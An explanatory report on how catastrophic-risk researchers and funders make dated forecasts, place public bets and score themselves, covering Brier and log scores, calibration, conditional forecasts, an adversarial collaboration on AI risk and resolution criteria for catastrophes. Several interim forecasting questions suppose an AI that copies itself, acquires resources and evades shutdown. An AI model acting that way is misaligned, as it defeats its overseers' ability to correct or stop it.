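# Dated forecasts, public bets and self-scoring by catastrophic-risk researchers and funders

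## What makes a risk claim checkable, and how forecasts are scored

Researchers who study catastrophic risks, such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics or loss of control over advanced AI, make claims about events that mostly have not happened, and foundations spend money based on those claims. Colleagues and critics often ask both groups for claims that someone can later check against what happened. An example is a forecast of an 11% probability that some state or group will use a nuclear weapon in combat by the end of 2022, against a military or civilian target and not as a warning shot, with the researchers who recorded the forecast declaring the outcome. The
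 claim that "the world could easily see another nuclear attack in our lifetime" is too vague to check in this way.

The rewritten claim has a defined event, a probability, a date and a judge. The event and probability come from a 1997 survey that Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored a quarter of a century later in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2024). The 34 forecasters included 11 specialists in nuclear proliferation, who gave the event an average probability of 11% over the next 25 years, while the others averaged 18%.

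Each addition makes a failed forecast harder to excuse. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) point out in *Forecasting Tournaments* that "might happen" can mean anything from 10% to 90% depending on context, so a forecaster who says only that can never be shown wrong. Forecasters whose predictions seem to have failed also tend to reply that the event will still come, which a date rules out, or that it very nearly came, which a definition and a judge rule out. Even with these additions, a single outcome rarely shows whether a probability was right. Had someone used a bomb in 2015, the specialists could have answered, correctly, that things with an 11% chance happen about one time in nine. Probabilities can be properly tested only as a group, using a scoring rule.

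Three practices have developed around claims of this kind. People publish dated probabilities, bet against each other in public with money or reputation at stake, and score themselves by judging their old predictions true or false and publishing the results.

Dated probabilities come from forecasting research, especially the work of the psychologist Philip Tetlock. His book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) drew on about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts, and his Good Judgment Project later won a tournament of more than 200 geopolitical questions that the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011 to 2013. The best-known public bet, made in 1980, was between the economist Julian Simon and the ecologist Paul Ehrlich, who expected population growth to exhaust resources. Ehrlich picked $200 worth each of copper, chrome, nickel, tin and tungsten, and Simon bet that their inflation-adjusted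 prices would be lower in 1990. Donella Meadows recounts that all five fell and Ehrlich owed $576.07. Econlib's *A Longer Term Simon Ehrlich Bet* cites a later calculation that Ehrlich would have won the same bet in some other decades.

Self-scoring by a funder has a shorter history. Open Philanthropy's *Internal Forecasts* dates the first numerical forecasts recorded by the grantmaker, now called Coefficient Giving, to early 2016. It wanted to state the predictions already implicit in its grant decisions and look back on them later. Luke Muehlhauser, then mainly responsible for forecasting there, admitted in *Efforts to Improve the Accuracy of Our Judgments and Forecasts* (2016) that staff were at first encouraging predictions without much effort to make them measurable.

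### Five forecasts scored by hand

Suppose an analyst makes five forecasts in January, all due on 31 December. The forecasts and their outcomes are invented.

| Event | Stated probability | Happened? | Squared gap | Log penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A research group publishes its promised report | 90% | Yes | 0.0100 | 0.105 |
| A certain vaccine enters its first human trial | 70% | Yes | 0.0900 | 0.357 |
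| A biosecurity bill passes | 40% | No | 0.1600 | 0.511 |
| A certain state leaves an arms treaty | 20% | No | 0.0400 | 0.223 |
| A certain laboratory reports an accidental infection | 5% | Yes | 0.9025 | 2.996 |
| **Average** | | | **0.2405** | **0.838** |

The Brier score is the average of the squared gaps. Write the stated probability as p, and the outcome as x, with x = 1 if the event happened and x = 0 if it did not:

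Brier score = average of (p − x)²

A perfect forecaster gets 0, someone who is certain and wrong every time gets 1, and someone who always says 50% gets exactly 0.25.

The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues put a minus sign in front, as the table does, so lower is better here too. A forecast of probability p then scores −ln(p) if the event happened and −ln(1 − p) if it did not. Always forecasting 50% gives a score of 0.693.

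The analyst beats the coin-flipper on the Brier score (0.2405 against 0.25) but loses clearly on the log score (0.838 against 0.693) because the laboratory infection happened. Without it, the analyst's averages would have been about 0.06 and 0.25, which are excellent. If the analyst had given the infection a 1% chance instead of 5%, the squared gap for that forecast would have risen only from 0.90 to 0.98, but the log penalty would have risen from 3.0 to 4.6. At 0%, the squared gap would be 1 and the log penalty would be infinite. Scorers avoid infinite penalties in practice. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, for example, changed every 0 to 1% and every 100% to 99% before taking logarithms.

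Both rules are "proper", meaning that forecasters score best, on average, by stating the probability they actually believe. Someone who believes 70% and says 70% has an expected Brier penalty of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Saying 100% instead raises the expected penalty to 0.30.

### Calibration and discrimination

A single score combines two abilities, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies. For example, about 70% of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance happen. Discrimination is how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that do not.

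A rival who gave 60% to every event in the table would be perfectly calibrated, because three of the five happened. The rival's Brier score would be 0.24, slightly better than our analyst's. Yet the rival did not separate likely events from unlikely ones, whereas the analyst gave an average of 55% to the events that happened and 30% to those that did not. The analyst's calibration can't be judged from this table, because one 5% forecast that came true may reflect carelessness or bad luck, and it takes many 5% forecasts to tell which.

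With enough forecasts, a formula from Murphy (1973) splits the Brier score into parts. Group N forecasts by the probability stated. Let n be the number of forecasts in a group, f the probability stated there, o the share of that group that came true, and b the base rate, here the share of all N that came true. Then

Brier score = calibration error + uncertainty − discrimination

- calibration error = (1/N) × the sum over groups of n(f − o)²
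- uncertainty = b(1 − b)
- discrimination = (1/N) × the sum over groups of n(o − b)²

Uncertainty depends only on the questions. It is largest when half the events happen and zero when all or none do. The rival who always says 60% has no calibration error and no discrimination, so the rival's score equals the uncertainty, 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

Splitting the Brier score into calibration and discrimination can show where an advantage comes from. In the surveys of 1988 and 1997, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues also asked which countries would openly declare themselves nuclear powers, and back the declaration with a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. Proliferation specialists had an average Brier score of 0.034 and everyone else 0.057. Their calibration errors were nearly the same, at 0.002 and 0.003. Nearly all of the difference came from discrimination, where the specialists scored 0.046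 and the others 0.023. The specialists were better at telling countries that would go nuclear, such as Pakistan and North Korea, from those that would not.

The original sources use "resolution" in two senses. Statisticians use it to mean discrimination, while forecasting platforms use it to mean declaring how a question came out. Prieto (2022) uses both senses in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, Open Philanthropy's analysis of its own record, writing that predictions "resolve" as true and that the organisation's "resolution" has room to improve. This report uses "discrimination" for the skill and "resolving" for declaring the outcome.

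### Muehlhauser's search for a track record

Most of the catastrophes people worry about are more than a few years off, so it would help to know how accurate forecasts are at that range. For *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for systematic, after-the-fact evaluations of large collections of forecasts that reached at least ten years ahead. He found a few, all with serious faults. He also gathered old forecasting exercises, intending to score them himself, but soon decided that the results would not be worth the effort. Finally, he commissioned a new study from researchers whose earlier review had been unusually open about its methods.

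His key finding was that little could be learned from the old exercises. He gave seven reasons, beginning with vague wording. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is easy to check. It is harder to check a 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, because nobody had said how accurate a reliable forecast must be. Another 1964 forecast was for a central data storage facility "with wide access" between 1971 and 1991. The growth of the internet makes that true in quite different decades, depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people.

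Precise wording did not always make a forecast easy to score. A 1967 forecast put the US population aged 14 and over at about 232 million in 2000, but the two sources that the commissioned researchers found gave substantially different figures, and one of them counted from age 15.

Forecasters also mostly left out how confident they were, or expressed it in words like "likely". If half of someone's predictions come true, that is a good record if they claimed 50% confidence but a bad one if they claimed 90%. Muehlhauser usually couldn't tell whether the questions had been hard, since hardly any exercise included a simple baseline, such as extrapolating the trend. The forecasters also had little incentive to be accurate, because as far as he could tell, nobody connected with even the most prominent studies had ever gone back to check them.

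In the commissioned study, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018), Carie Mullins and her team examined 769 forecasts from 16 documents, including *The Limits to Growth* and a well-known 1964 RAND exercise. They excluded only eight as unassessable, but this does not clearly rebut Muehlhauser, because they used a lexicon that assigned fixed meanings to vague terms. They established the facts for 435 of the remaining 761 forecasts (57%), and lacked the time or good sources to do so for the rest. They rated 41% of the 435 as needing moderate or heavy interpretation. Several forecasts concerned Yugoslavia or the Soviet Union, which no longer exist. One predicted that the military would be using a "lightweight, rocket-type personnel armament" by 1984. The bazooka dates from 1942, so the researchers supposed that they must be misreading the forecast.

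Mullins counted a forecast as a success if the event came within a margin of 30% of the forecast's length, so a ten-year forecast could be off by three years in either direction. By that standard, 152 of the 435 forecasts (about 35%) succeeded. She concluded that every forecasting method had done better than uninformed guessing. Muehlhauser, who had paid for the study, advised against drawing major conclusions from it. In footnotes, he called the guessing model behind her conclusion unconvincing and objected that the study treated every forecast as a claim about the year in which something would first occur, which led to some odd verdicts. The 35% is also nearly uninterpretable because, without stated probabilities, nobody knows what share the forecasters expected to get right.

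Governments, the United Nations, NASA and several think tanks published decades of forecasts in a form that made it almost impossible to tell how good they were. This doesn't show that long-range forecasting fails, but it is the strongest evidence that dated probabilities and self-scoring are needed. The evidence is limited, since Muehlhauser called his search an initial exploration. Open Philanthropy also chose the documents for Mullins partly for their analytical rigour, so more casual warnings probably fare worse.

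He also wrote that most of Open Philanthropy's own forecasts were loosely worded, many of them too loosely to judge, because the factors that matter most to a grant are nearly impossible to state exactly or would take too much work to pin down. He concluded that Open Philanthropy would keep making numerical long-range forecasts and might eventually learn something about its own forecasting.

In a discussion of the study on the forum LessWrong, a former prediction-market trader objected to the question itself, arguing that an accuracy figure reflects the chosen questions as much as the forecasters. Anyone can predict that the sun will exist in ten years, for example, but nobody can predict a coin toss. Others replied that one could still sort kinds of question by how predictable they are. That seems right, and Tetlock's long-range data make it roughly possible.

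The 25-year forecasts that came due in 2022 have filled part of the gap that Muehlhauser found. On proliferation, the specialists beat both the generalists and a baseline that used the true base rates, which no one could have known in advance. On secessions and border changes, they had no edge over the generalists (0.097 against 0.092, a difference well within chance). Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues acknowledge that they picked questions to give forecasters a reasonable chance of success, and that the period turned out to be placid. They also excluded very rare events by requiring that at least 5% of the possible changes occur within 25 years.

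The question about nuclear war failed that test. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki, and the survey put the question in a category of its own. Most of the events that catastrophic-risk researchers care about also have no record of hits and misses to score, and a good record on frequent events may be little guide to accuracy on these. The 1997 forecasters also estimated the probability of nuclear use within a century. Specialists and generalists both gave about 40%, and the forecast period ends in 2097.

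The scoring rule rewards honesty on ordinary questions, but not on human extinction. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 10% chance of extinction by 2100. If humanity survives, a forecast of 10% gets a squared gap of 0.01, 1% gets 0.0001, and 0% gets a perfect 0. If humanity does not survive, a forecast of 0% should score 1, but nobody will be left to record it. The only scores anyone can collect favour the lowest number, so the forecaster has a reason to say 0%.

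## Turning a warning into a probability with a date

No one can fairly score a forecast of human extinction, but most warnings also imply something about the next few years, and the person giving the warning can write that part down. The steps, in order, are:

1. Name the event.
2. Choose a horizon that ends on a calendar date.
3. State the number.
4. Say what the number is conditional on.
5. Add interim questions that someone can judge sooner.
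6. Publish all of it with a date stamp.
7. Log later changes without erasing the old number.

### Event, horizon and number

People who discuss the dangers of AI often ask each other for their "p(doom)", the probability that AI will bring about some disaster. In *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, a discussion on LessWrong, one commenter objects that "doom" covers AI takeover, human extinction and the loss of all value in the future, which have quite different probabilities. Forecasters in a 2022 tournament held by the Forecasting Research Institute also gave different probabilities to different outcomes. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the median AI expert gave a 12% chance to an AI catastrophe by 2100 but only 3% to extinction. The median "superforecaster", a generalist with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, gave 2.13%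 and 0.38%.

Some forecasts are impossible to judge even when their terms are precisely defined. For a later study, the institute defined an existential catastrophe as either extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", in which world population stays below one million, or annual output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. Forecasters can reason about such a collapse, but nobody alive in 2100 could confirm that one had occurred. Muehlhauser warns that turning a vague expectation into a precise statement can take substantial skill. He suggests getting help from specialists, or publishing the vague version and accepting that nobody may ever be able to judge it.

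A forecast needs a calendar date as its deadline because a forecast for "the next hundred years", repeated every year, never comes due. With a fixed date, the probability should fall as that date approaches. Someone who in 2020 put the chance of a catastrophe by 2120 at one in six (about 17%), assuming equal risk each year, should put it at about 15% by 2030.

The format of the number matters too, especially for small probabilities. In a survey on existential risk that the institute published in 2023, the median respondent put human extinction by 2100 at 5% when the question asked for a percentage. When it asked for a "1 in X" chance, the median was about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. Writing the number both ways is a quick check, because someone who is comfortable with 0.1% but startled by "1 in 1,000" hasn't settled on a belief yet.

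### From a century to a decade

In his book *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the total risk of an existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six. Suppose the hazard, meaning the chance of catastrophe in a given year if none has happened yet, is constant at r. Humanity then gets through the century with probability (1 − r)^100, so

r = 1 − (5/6)^(1/100) ≈ 0.18% a year

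and the chance over ten years is 1 − (5/6)^(1/10) ≈ 1.8%. Simply dividing one in six by 100 or by 10 gives nearly the same answers (0.17% and 1.7%), but this shortcut fails for large risks. A 90% risk over a century is about 21% a decade, not 9%.

The hazard can change over the century. Someone who expects technology to become steadily more dangerous will put most of the risk late, while someone who expects one perilous transition soon will put most of it early. If the hazards over a period add up to H, the chance of catastrophe in that period is 1 − e^(−H). A one-in-six chance over the whole century requires H = 0.182, but this total can be spread over the years in many ways.

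| Hazard over the century | First decade | Last decade, if humanity reaches it | Whole century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1.8% | 1.8% | 16.7% |
| Rises in a straight line from zero | 0.18% | 3.4% | 16.7% |
| Doubles every 20 years | 0.24% | 5.4% | 16.7% |
| Halves every 20 years | 5.4% | 0.24% | 16.7% |

The probability for the first decade varies thirtyfold between rows, so an author who publishes only the century figure says almost nothing about the years in which readers could check the forecast. If the first decade passes without a catastrophe, the author can say that the danger was always going to come later.

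Even with a constant hazard, a decade without catastrophe is weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose an observer thinks the chance of catastrophe over the century is equally likely to be one in six or a sceptic's one in a thousand. The chance of ten years without catastrophe is 98.2% at the higher figure and 99.99% at the lower, so after such a decade the observer's confidence in the higher figure should fall from 50% to 49.5%.

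In the institute's 2024 report on AI, a group of worried experts and a group of sceptics gave fairly close probabilities for a very bad outcome in the next thousand years, but differed on the timing. The outcomes considered were extinction caused by AI, the loss of half the population, or very low human well-being. The median probability was 40% in the worried group and 30% among the sceptics. The worried group placed most of its probability before 2100, while the sceptics spread theirs more evenly over the millennium. Asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, the median worried participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450.

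### Forecasts with a condition

Many warnings include an "unless". Suppose a biosecurity researcher says that, if no new law on laboratory safety passes by the end of 2028, there is a 6% chance that an engineered pathogen will kill at least 10,000 people by the end of 2040. If a law passes, the forecast is void and scorers leave it out whatever happens later, as a bookmaker returns the stakes when a match is cancelled. The void forecast is not evidence that the law prevented an outbreak, as the researcher may believe, or that there was never much danger, as a critic may believe.

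Someone who attaches an unlikely condition to every warning can therefore build up a long public record with hardly anything in it to score. To avoid this, the researcher should forecast both branches and the condition itself. Say she gives the law a 60% chance of passing, and an outbreak a 3% chance if it does. Her overall probability is then

0.4 × 6% + 0.6 × 3% = 4.2%

and at least two of her numbers can be scored, whichever way the vote goes.

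The "if" in a conditional forecast can also be read in two ways. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who would be more worried about AI if the US government passed a set of AI regulations. The forecaster might believe that the regulations do harm, but more plausibly thinks that they would help and that a government would pass them only if AI had become alarming. Most participants in their study seem to have read the conditions in this second way, as evidence about what the world would be like. A policymaker who wants to know whether a law would reduce the risk needs to ask explicitly for a forecast of the law's effect with everything else held equal.

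A conditional number is also easy to misquote. One replacement for p(doom) considered in the LessWrong discussion is the probability of doom "if we build superintelligence soon under present conditions using present techniques". A commenter replies that the condition will fail because developers will use whatever techniques exist at the time. They also expect people to quote the answer as if it described the path the world is actually on.

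### Choosing questions that separate warners from sceptics

A decade without catastrophe shows little, so warners need questions with earlier answers. A good interim question could go either way, and its answer should change what people believe about the later catastrophe. The answer can show whether warners or sceptics have more accurate expectations of the next few years, or it can bring their views of the catastrophe closer together. The institute looked for questions that do both and found few.

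In April and May 2023, 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics took part in an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find evidence that would change their minds. The sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the 2022 tournament. The organisers expected the worried group, which included safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended some of that group. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median worried participant 31 hours reading, debating online and summarising each other's views on video calls.

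Both groups' forecasts barely moved. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Some of that fall came from GPT-4's recent release and governments starting to respond, rather than from the debate. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap between the groups, since each could summarise the other's best arguments well.

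The participants and organisers suggested about 250 ideas for questions, nearly all to be judged by 2030. Every two weeks, the organisers turned about 11 of the best into forecasting questions, for a total of 33, and participants spent about ten minutes on each. Participants then spent about an hour on each of four questions. They gave the probability of a "yes" and the probability of catastrophe if the answer was yes. The organisers used these and each person's original forecast to calculate the probability of catastrophe if the answer was no.

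They rated each question by its "value of information", meaning how much a person expects to learn about the catastrophe from the answer. Their published figures match the expected fall in the log penalty. In their example, Alice gives catastrophe a 20% chance. She gives a 35% chance that AI will show by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. She puts the chance of catastrophe at 28% if that happens, which implies 15.7% if it does not. Learning the answer to the AI question would lower her expected log penalty on the catastrophe question from 0.500 to 0.490. Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would cut it to zero, so the AI question is worth about 2% of the maximum, roughly as much as the best questions were worth to the worried group.

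The table gives the median answers for five of the questions, with the worried group first and the sceptics second in each pair.

| Question, to be judged by 2030 | Chance of yes | Catastrophe by 2100 if yes | Catastrophe by 2100 if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| The testing group METR, or a similar one, finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% | 22.8% / 0.1% |
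| Three of five named AI safety researchers say they have halved their estimates of catastrophe | 20% / 3% | 6% / 0.1% | 32.4% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 1% | 16.7% / 0.02% |
| The US requires testing of AI systems before deployment | 80% / 10% | 21% / 0.1% | 21% / 0.1% |
| Two of the US, China, the EU and Russia are in a declared war for at least a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 0.2% | 18.9% / 0.12% |

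The question about mandatory testing would be a good test of which group forecasts policy better, because the groups' median forecasts are 80% and 10%. But the typical member of either group would learn nothing about catastrophe from the answer. The same was true of five other questions, including whether US economic growth would average at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030.

Among questions that would be settled by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people it already trusted (safety researchers for the worried group, superforecasters for the sceptics) would change their minds. Such questions are easy to judge, but the answers depend on other people's views, and those people will still need evidence from the world.

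The organisers calculated how far the answer to each question would narrow the disagreement between pairs of opponents. The METR question would narrow it most on average. One typical pair, under the aliases Blake and Yael, started 22.7 percentage points apart, at 0.2% and 22.9%. If the answer is yes, Yael rises to 30.5% while Blake hardly moves, so the gap grows to about 30 points. If it is no, Yael drops to 19.4% and the gap shrinks to about 19. The organisers combined the pair's forecasts into a 22% chance of yes and reported an expected gap of 21.48 points, a reduction of about 5%. Weighting the two gaps directly gives about 21.7 points, an even smaller reduction. Most of the convergence would come from worried people relaxing after years without bad news. Sceptics said a yes would make them ten times more worried, but they gave a yes only a 1% chance.

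The 5% does not show that evidence cannot resolve the disagreement. The questions covered seven of the 77 years to 2100, and participants did not say what they would think if several surprising things happened together. The sceptics' low starting point also limits how much they can expect their estimates to rise. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% cannot, without contradicting themselves, see more than a 10% chance of later raising it to 1% or above, because the average of their possible future estimates would then exceed 0.1%. With 11 people on each side, chosen because they disagreed, most of the rankings could also be due to chance.

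The two sides may also picture different events when they imagine a "yes". A worried forecaster may imagine an AI that withstands governments' attempts to turn it off, while a sceptic may imagine a system that technically meets the criteria. One participant objected that the capabilities might exist only "in a very weak" form. Tighter wording helps, but the two sides have to agree on it before the answer is known. The journal *Risk Analysis* later published a peer-reviewed version of the study, Rosenberg's *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

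The institute has since set up a standing panel of AI experts, whom it surveys repeatedly and compares with superforecasters. In 2025, the experts gave a 28% chance to a scenario of slow progress, in which AI is a useful assistant but doesn't transform society. This forecast is about AI's capabilities rather than the risk of catastrophe. Dates from any such panel can be misread if they come with a condition. Suppose experts gave an 80% chance of human-level AI arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a median arrival date of 2050. Readers who overlooked the condition would think the experts gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2050, but the two answers together imply only about 40%.

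### Publishing the number and logging changes

A forecast needs a date stamp that the forecaster cannot quietly alter. Forecasting platforms provide one, and so do public web archives. Rosenberg and colleagues put archived copies beside the web links in their report so that readers could still check the sources if a page changed, and a forecaster can archive a prediction in the same way.

When the number changes, the author should add a new line with a date and a reason and leave the old line where it is. The biosecurity researcher's log might look like this:

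| Date | Law passes by end of 2028 | Outbreak if no law | Outbreak if law | Overall | Reason for entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | 60% | 6% | 3% | 4.2% | First forecast |
| 1 December 2027 | 45% | 6% | 3% | 4.65% | A committee delays the bill |
| 1 October 2028 | Passed | Void | 3% | 3% | The law passes |

Her overall figure rose and then fell, although she never changed her mind about how dangerous the pathogens were or how much the law would help. Without her reasons, a reader might take the last line as a retreat from her warning. Real forecasters also lower their estimates for reasons other than deciding that the threat itself is less dangerous. Six of the 11 worried participants in the 2023 study lowered theirs, and three of the six cited policymakers' response as a reason. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because public concern had made a slowdown in AI research more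 likely.

The author should also say in advance whether scoring will use the first entry, the last, or an average weighted by how long each was in force. Otherwise, someone who moves to 95% the day before the deadline can claim credit for that forecast.

### Those who decline to give a number

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the best-known people warning about AI, mostly refuses to give probabilities or dates. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he called naming particular years "a cognitively harmful sort of activity". He feared that if he tried to rely on probabilities he had put into words, they would be "stupider than my intuitions", and he added that thinking about timelines is not great for one's mental health. In his 2008 essay *When (Not) To Use Probabilities*, he had already advised against using a non-numerical process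 to produce what looks like a numerical probability.

Some readers trace the popularity of p(doom) to Yudkowsky's later post "Death with Dignity", which discussed humanity's chances in terms of log-odds (the logarithm of the odds). In an exchange quoted in *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, he replied that the post was about changing those odds and "at no point tried to give an absolute number". He would rather ask people what minimum policy they think would prevent extinction. That question may start a better conversation, but nobody can score the answers for accuracy.

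Another participant in the discussion compares a stated probability to an average. Two people can both report an average of seven from entirely different sets of numbers, and they will wrongly conclude that they agree. This participant also leaves numbers out of posts because about half of the comments would otherwise be about the number.

One reply to these objections, made in *In partial defence of p(doom)*, is that the number is a quick way to find out where someone stands. It argues that if an employee of an AI company gives a figure below 1%, the conversation should begin with the basic arguments, and if the figure is 80%, it can go straight to what the employee ought to do. The essay's author gives a figure of about 80%, admits to being badly calibrated on such things, and says that calibration isn't the point. This is a fair defence of using the question to open a conversation, but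 it doesn't answer Yudkowsky's worry about bad numbers.

In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, says that decision-makers already rely on implicit forecasts and would do better to make them explicit. Yudkowsky partly concedes this, writing in 2021 that his behaviour "seems to reveal a distribution whose median seems to fall well before 2050". Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* also notes that Yudkowsky once bet the economist Bryan Caplan at even odds, though not entirely seriously, that the world would end by 2030.

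People can test whether stated probabilities are worse than intuitions by using questions that will be settled soon. Yudkowsky's objection is therefore much stronger against a probability of doom by 2100, which no one will ever score, than against a probability for what METR will find by 2030. Someone who refuses to give a probability of doom can still forecast METR's findings.

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes describing a risk with two numbers instead of a single probability. Lohn imagines a die with three visible faces, one with a star and two blank, and three hidden ones. The "Belief" that it will land on a star is 1/6, because one face certainly has a star. The "Plausibility" is 4/6, because as many as four faces could have one. Someone forced to give a single probability might say 1/3, based on the visible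 faces, but this would hide how much is unknown.

Under this method, the worried group's 25% could reflect very different states of mind. One expert might assign 0.25 to evidence for catastrophe and 0.75 to evidence against, with no ignorance. Another might assign 0.001 for, 0.003 against and 0.996 to ignorance. Both have the same ratio of evidence for to evidence against, but a policymaker would want to know which expert was speaking. Lohn is right that a single number doesn't show this difference, and asking how strong the evidence is on each side takes little effort. But the second expert's range, 0.1% to 99.7%, is too wide to check because almost any outcome would be consistent with it. The expert still has to pick a number before anyone can score the forecast.

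## Writing resolution criteria for a catastrophe

The biosecurity researcher forecast the chance of an engineered pathogen killing at least 10,000 people by the end of 2040. Suppose an outbreak starts in November 2040, officials have counted 8,000 deaths by New Year and 14,000 by March, and scientists disagree about whether anyone engineered the virus. Her forecast has an event, a probability and a date, yet nobody can say whether the event happened. She also needs resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding the outcome. For a catastrophe, they should cover:

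1. Size: how many deaths, what share of humanity, or how large a fall in economic output.
2. Time window: how quickly the harm must occur.
3. Deadline: what must have happened by the final date.
4. Data source: whose figures count.
5. Revisions: which version of those figures counts.
6. Early settlement: whether anyone can declare a Yes before the deadline.
7. Fallback: what to do if the source or the adjudicator, the person or body that decides unclear cases, no longer exists.
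8. Cause: what must have brought the harm about, and who decides.

### Size and time window

The review article *Extinction of the human species* notes that global catastrophic risks have no single crisp definition, and forecasters have used very different ones. Williams' *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* and Rose Hadshar's companion post on AI give the wordings from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). They compare these with definitions from the forecasting platform Metaculus, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, and a 2008 survey by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. The table adds Metaculus' 2022 question *Will there be a novel pathogen that kills over 25 million people*.

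| Source | What must happen | Scale, with 8 billion people alive |
|---|---|---|
| XPT, catastrophe | At least 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period die from the cause in question | 800 million deaths |
| XPT, pathogens | A pathogen kills more than 1% of humanity within five years | 80 million deaths |
| XPT, extinction | World population falls below 5,000 | Nearly everyone dies |
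| Metaculus, AI | An AI failure reduces the population by more than 10% | A fall of 800 million |
| Metaculus, biological risk | The population falls by more than 95% by 2100 | A fall of 7.6 billion |
| Metaculus, novel pathogen | A novel pathogen kills over 25 million people in 2022–2031 | 25 million deaths |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, AI | Superintelligent AI kills 1 billion people | 1 billion deaths |
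| Carlsmith, AI | Power-seeking AI systems do over $1 trillion of damage by 2070 | Possibly no deaths |

The XPT and Metaculus both use a 10% threshold for an AI catastrophe, but the XPT counts deaths and Metaculus counts the fall in population, which births partly offset. The world's population is growing by about 70 million a year. If a disaster killed 800 million people over five years while births and other deaths continued as usual, the population would fall by only about 450 million, or less than 6%. The XPT question would then resolve Yes and the Metaculus question would resolve No.

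A death toll is easy to picture and to compare with official counts, but its meaning changes as the population grows, so a share of humanity suits questions about 2100 better. Criteria based on lost output or damage can cover a collapse that kills few people directly, but they must exclude ordinary recessions and specify which year's dollars count. Another Metaculus question, listed beside Anthony's *Pandemic series*, is about when a biological attack on crops or livestock will cause at least 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage in 2021 dollars. Because either harm is enough, the forecast will mostly be about whichever threshold is easier to reach, probably the damage.

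The threshold also affects how much people seem to disagree. Williams reports that the median superforecaster gave a 4% chance, and the median biorisk expert a 10.25% chance, that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. For a pathogen killing at least 10%, the figures were 0.8% and 3%, and for extinction they were 0.01% and 1%. The experts' figure is less than three times the superforecasters' at the lowest threshold and 100 times theirs at the highest. Only seven biorisk experts completed the survey behind the last two pairs of figures, so the exact ratios mean little, but a question about extinction alone will show much larger relative disagreement than one about 1% of humanity dying.

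Lower thresholds also have more historical precedents. Most XPT teams found natural epidemics that had killed more than 1% of humanity within five years, and their most common estimate of the base rate was 0.3% to 0.35% a year. A 10% threshold may have no precedent. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* points out that the Black Death and the Mongol conquests each killed about 20% of humanity, but over a few decades. If the deaths were spread evenly over 20 years, only about 5% died in any five-year period, and neither disaster would count. A short window excludes slow changes in mortality and makes it easier to establish a cause, but a long one is better for a nuclear war, in which many people might die in a famine years later.

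Question writers can also ask for a number instead of choosing a threshold. Metaculus' *What will be the maximum global single-year death toll* (2021) asks for the largest toll from one pandemic in any year from 2022 to 2121. Its 22 forecasters gave a median of 38.2 million, with the middle half of their combined forecast running from 11.8 million to 100 million. This format avoids disputes over whether 24.9 million deaths should count differently from 25.1 million. But the forecasters still have to agree on a source, and a toll spread over two years gives a lower answer than the same toll in one.

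For unfamiliar harms, an author can set the threshold by comparison with something that already happens. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, turned interviews with 24 experts and superforecasters into forecasting questions about AI. One question asks whether AI systems will stop at least 5% of voting-age citizens in a liberal democracy from taking part in a national election. The criteria include a comparison figure: disenfranchised felons make up about 2.5% of the voting-age population in the United States, so the threshold is about twice an existing level of exclusion.

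### What the deadline applies to

The headline of the 25-million question is about a novel pathogen that kills "between 2022 and 2031 (inclusive)". The headline alone doesn't make clear whether the pathogen must appear in those years or only the deaths must occur in them. If the deaths must occur in that period, a pandemic that starts in October 2031 and kills 30 million people in 2032 doesn't count. If the pandemic only has to start in that period, the adjudicator may have to wait years for the total number of deaths.

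Asterisk's *What Comes After COVID* takes the second approach. Its forecaster asks whether a pandemic will begin between 2023 and 2032 and kill more than 20 million people, defining a pandemic by the number it "ultimately" kills. For a question on the prediction-market site Manifold, *Will a Novel Disease Identified by 2025 Cause Over 100 Deaths*, health authorities must identify the disease by the end of 2025, and it must cause more than 100 confirmed deaths by the end of 2027. Using two deadlines is the best of the three arrangements because it gives late outbreaks time to develop and still has a final date.

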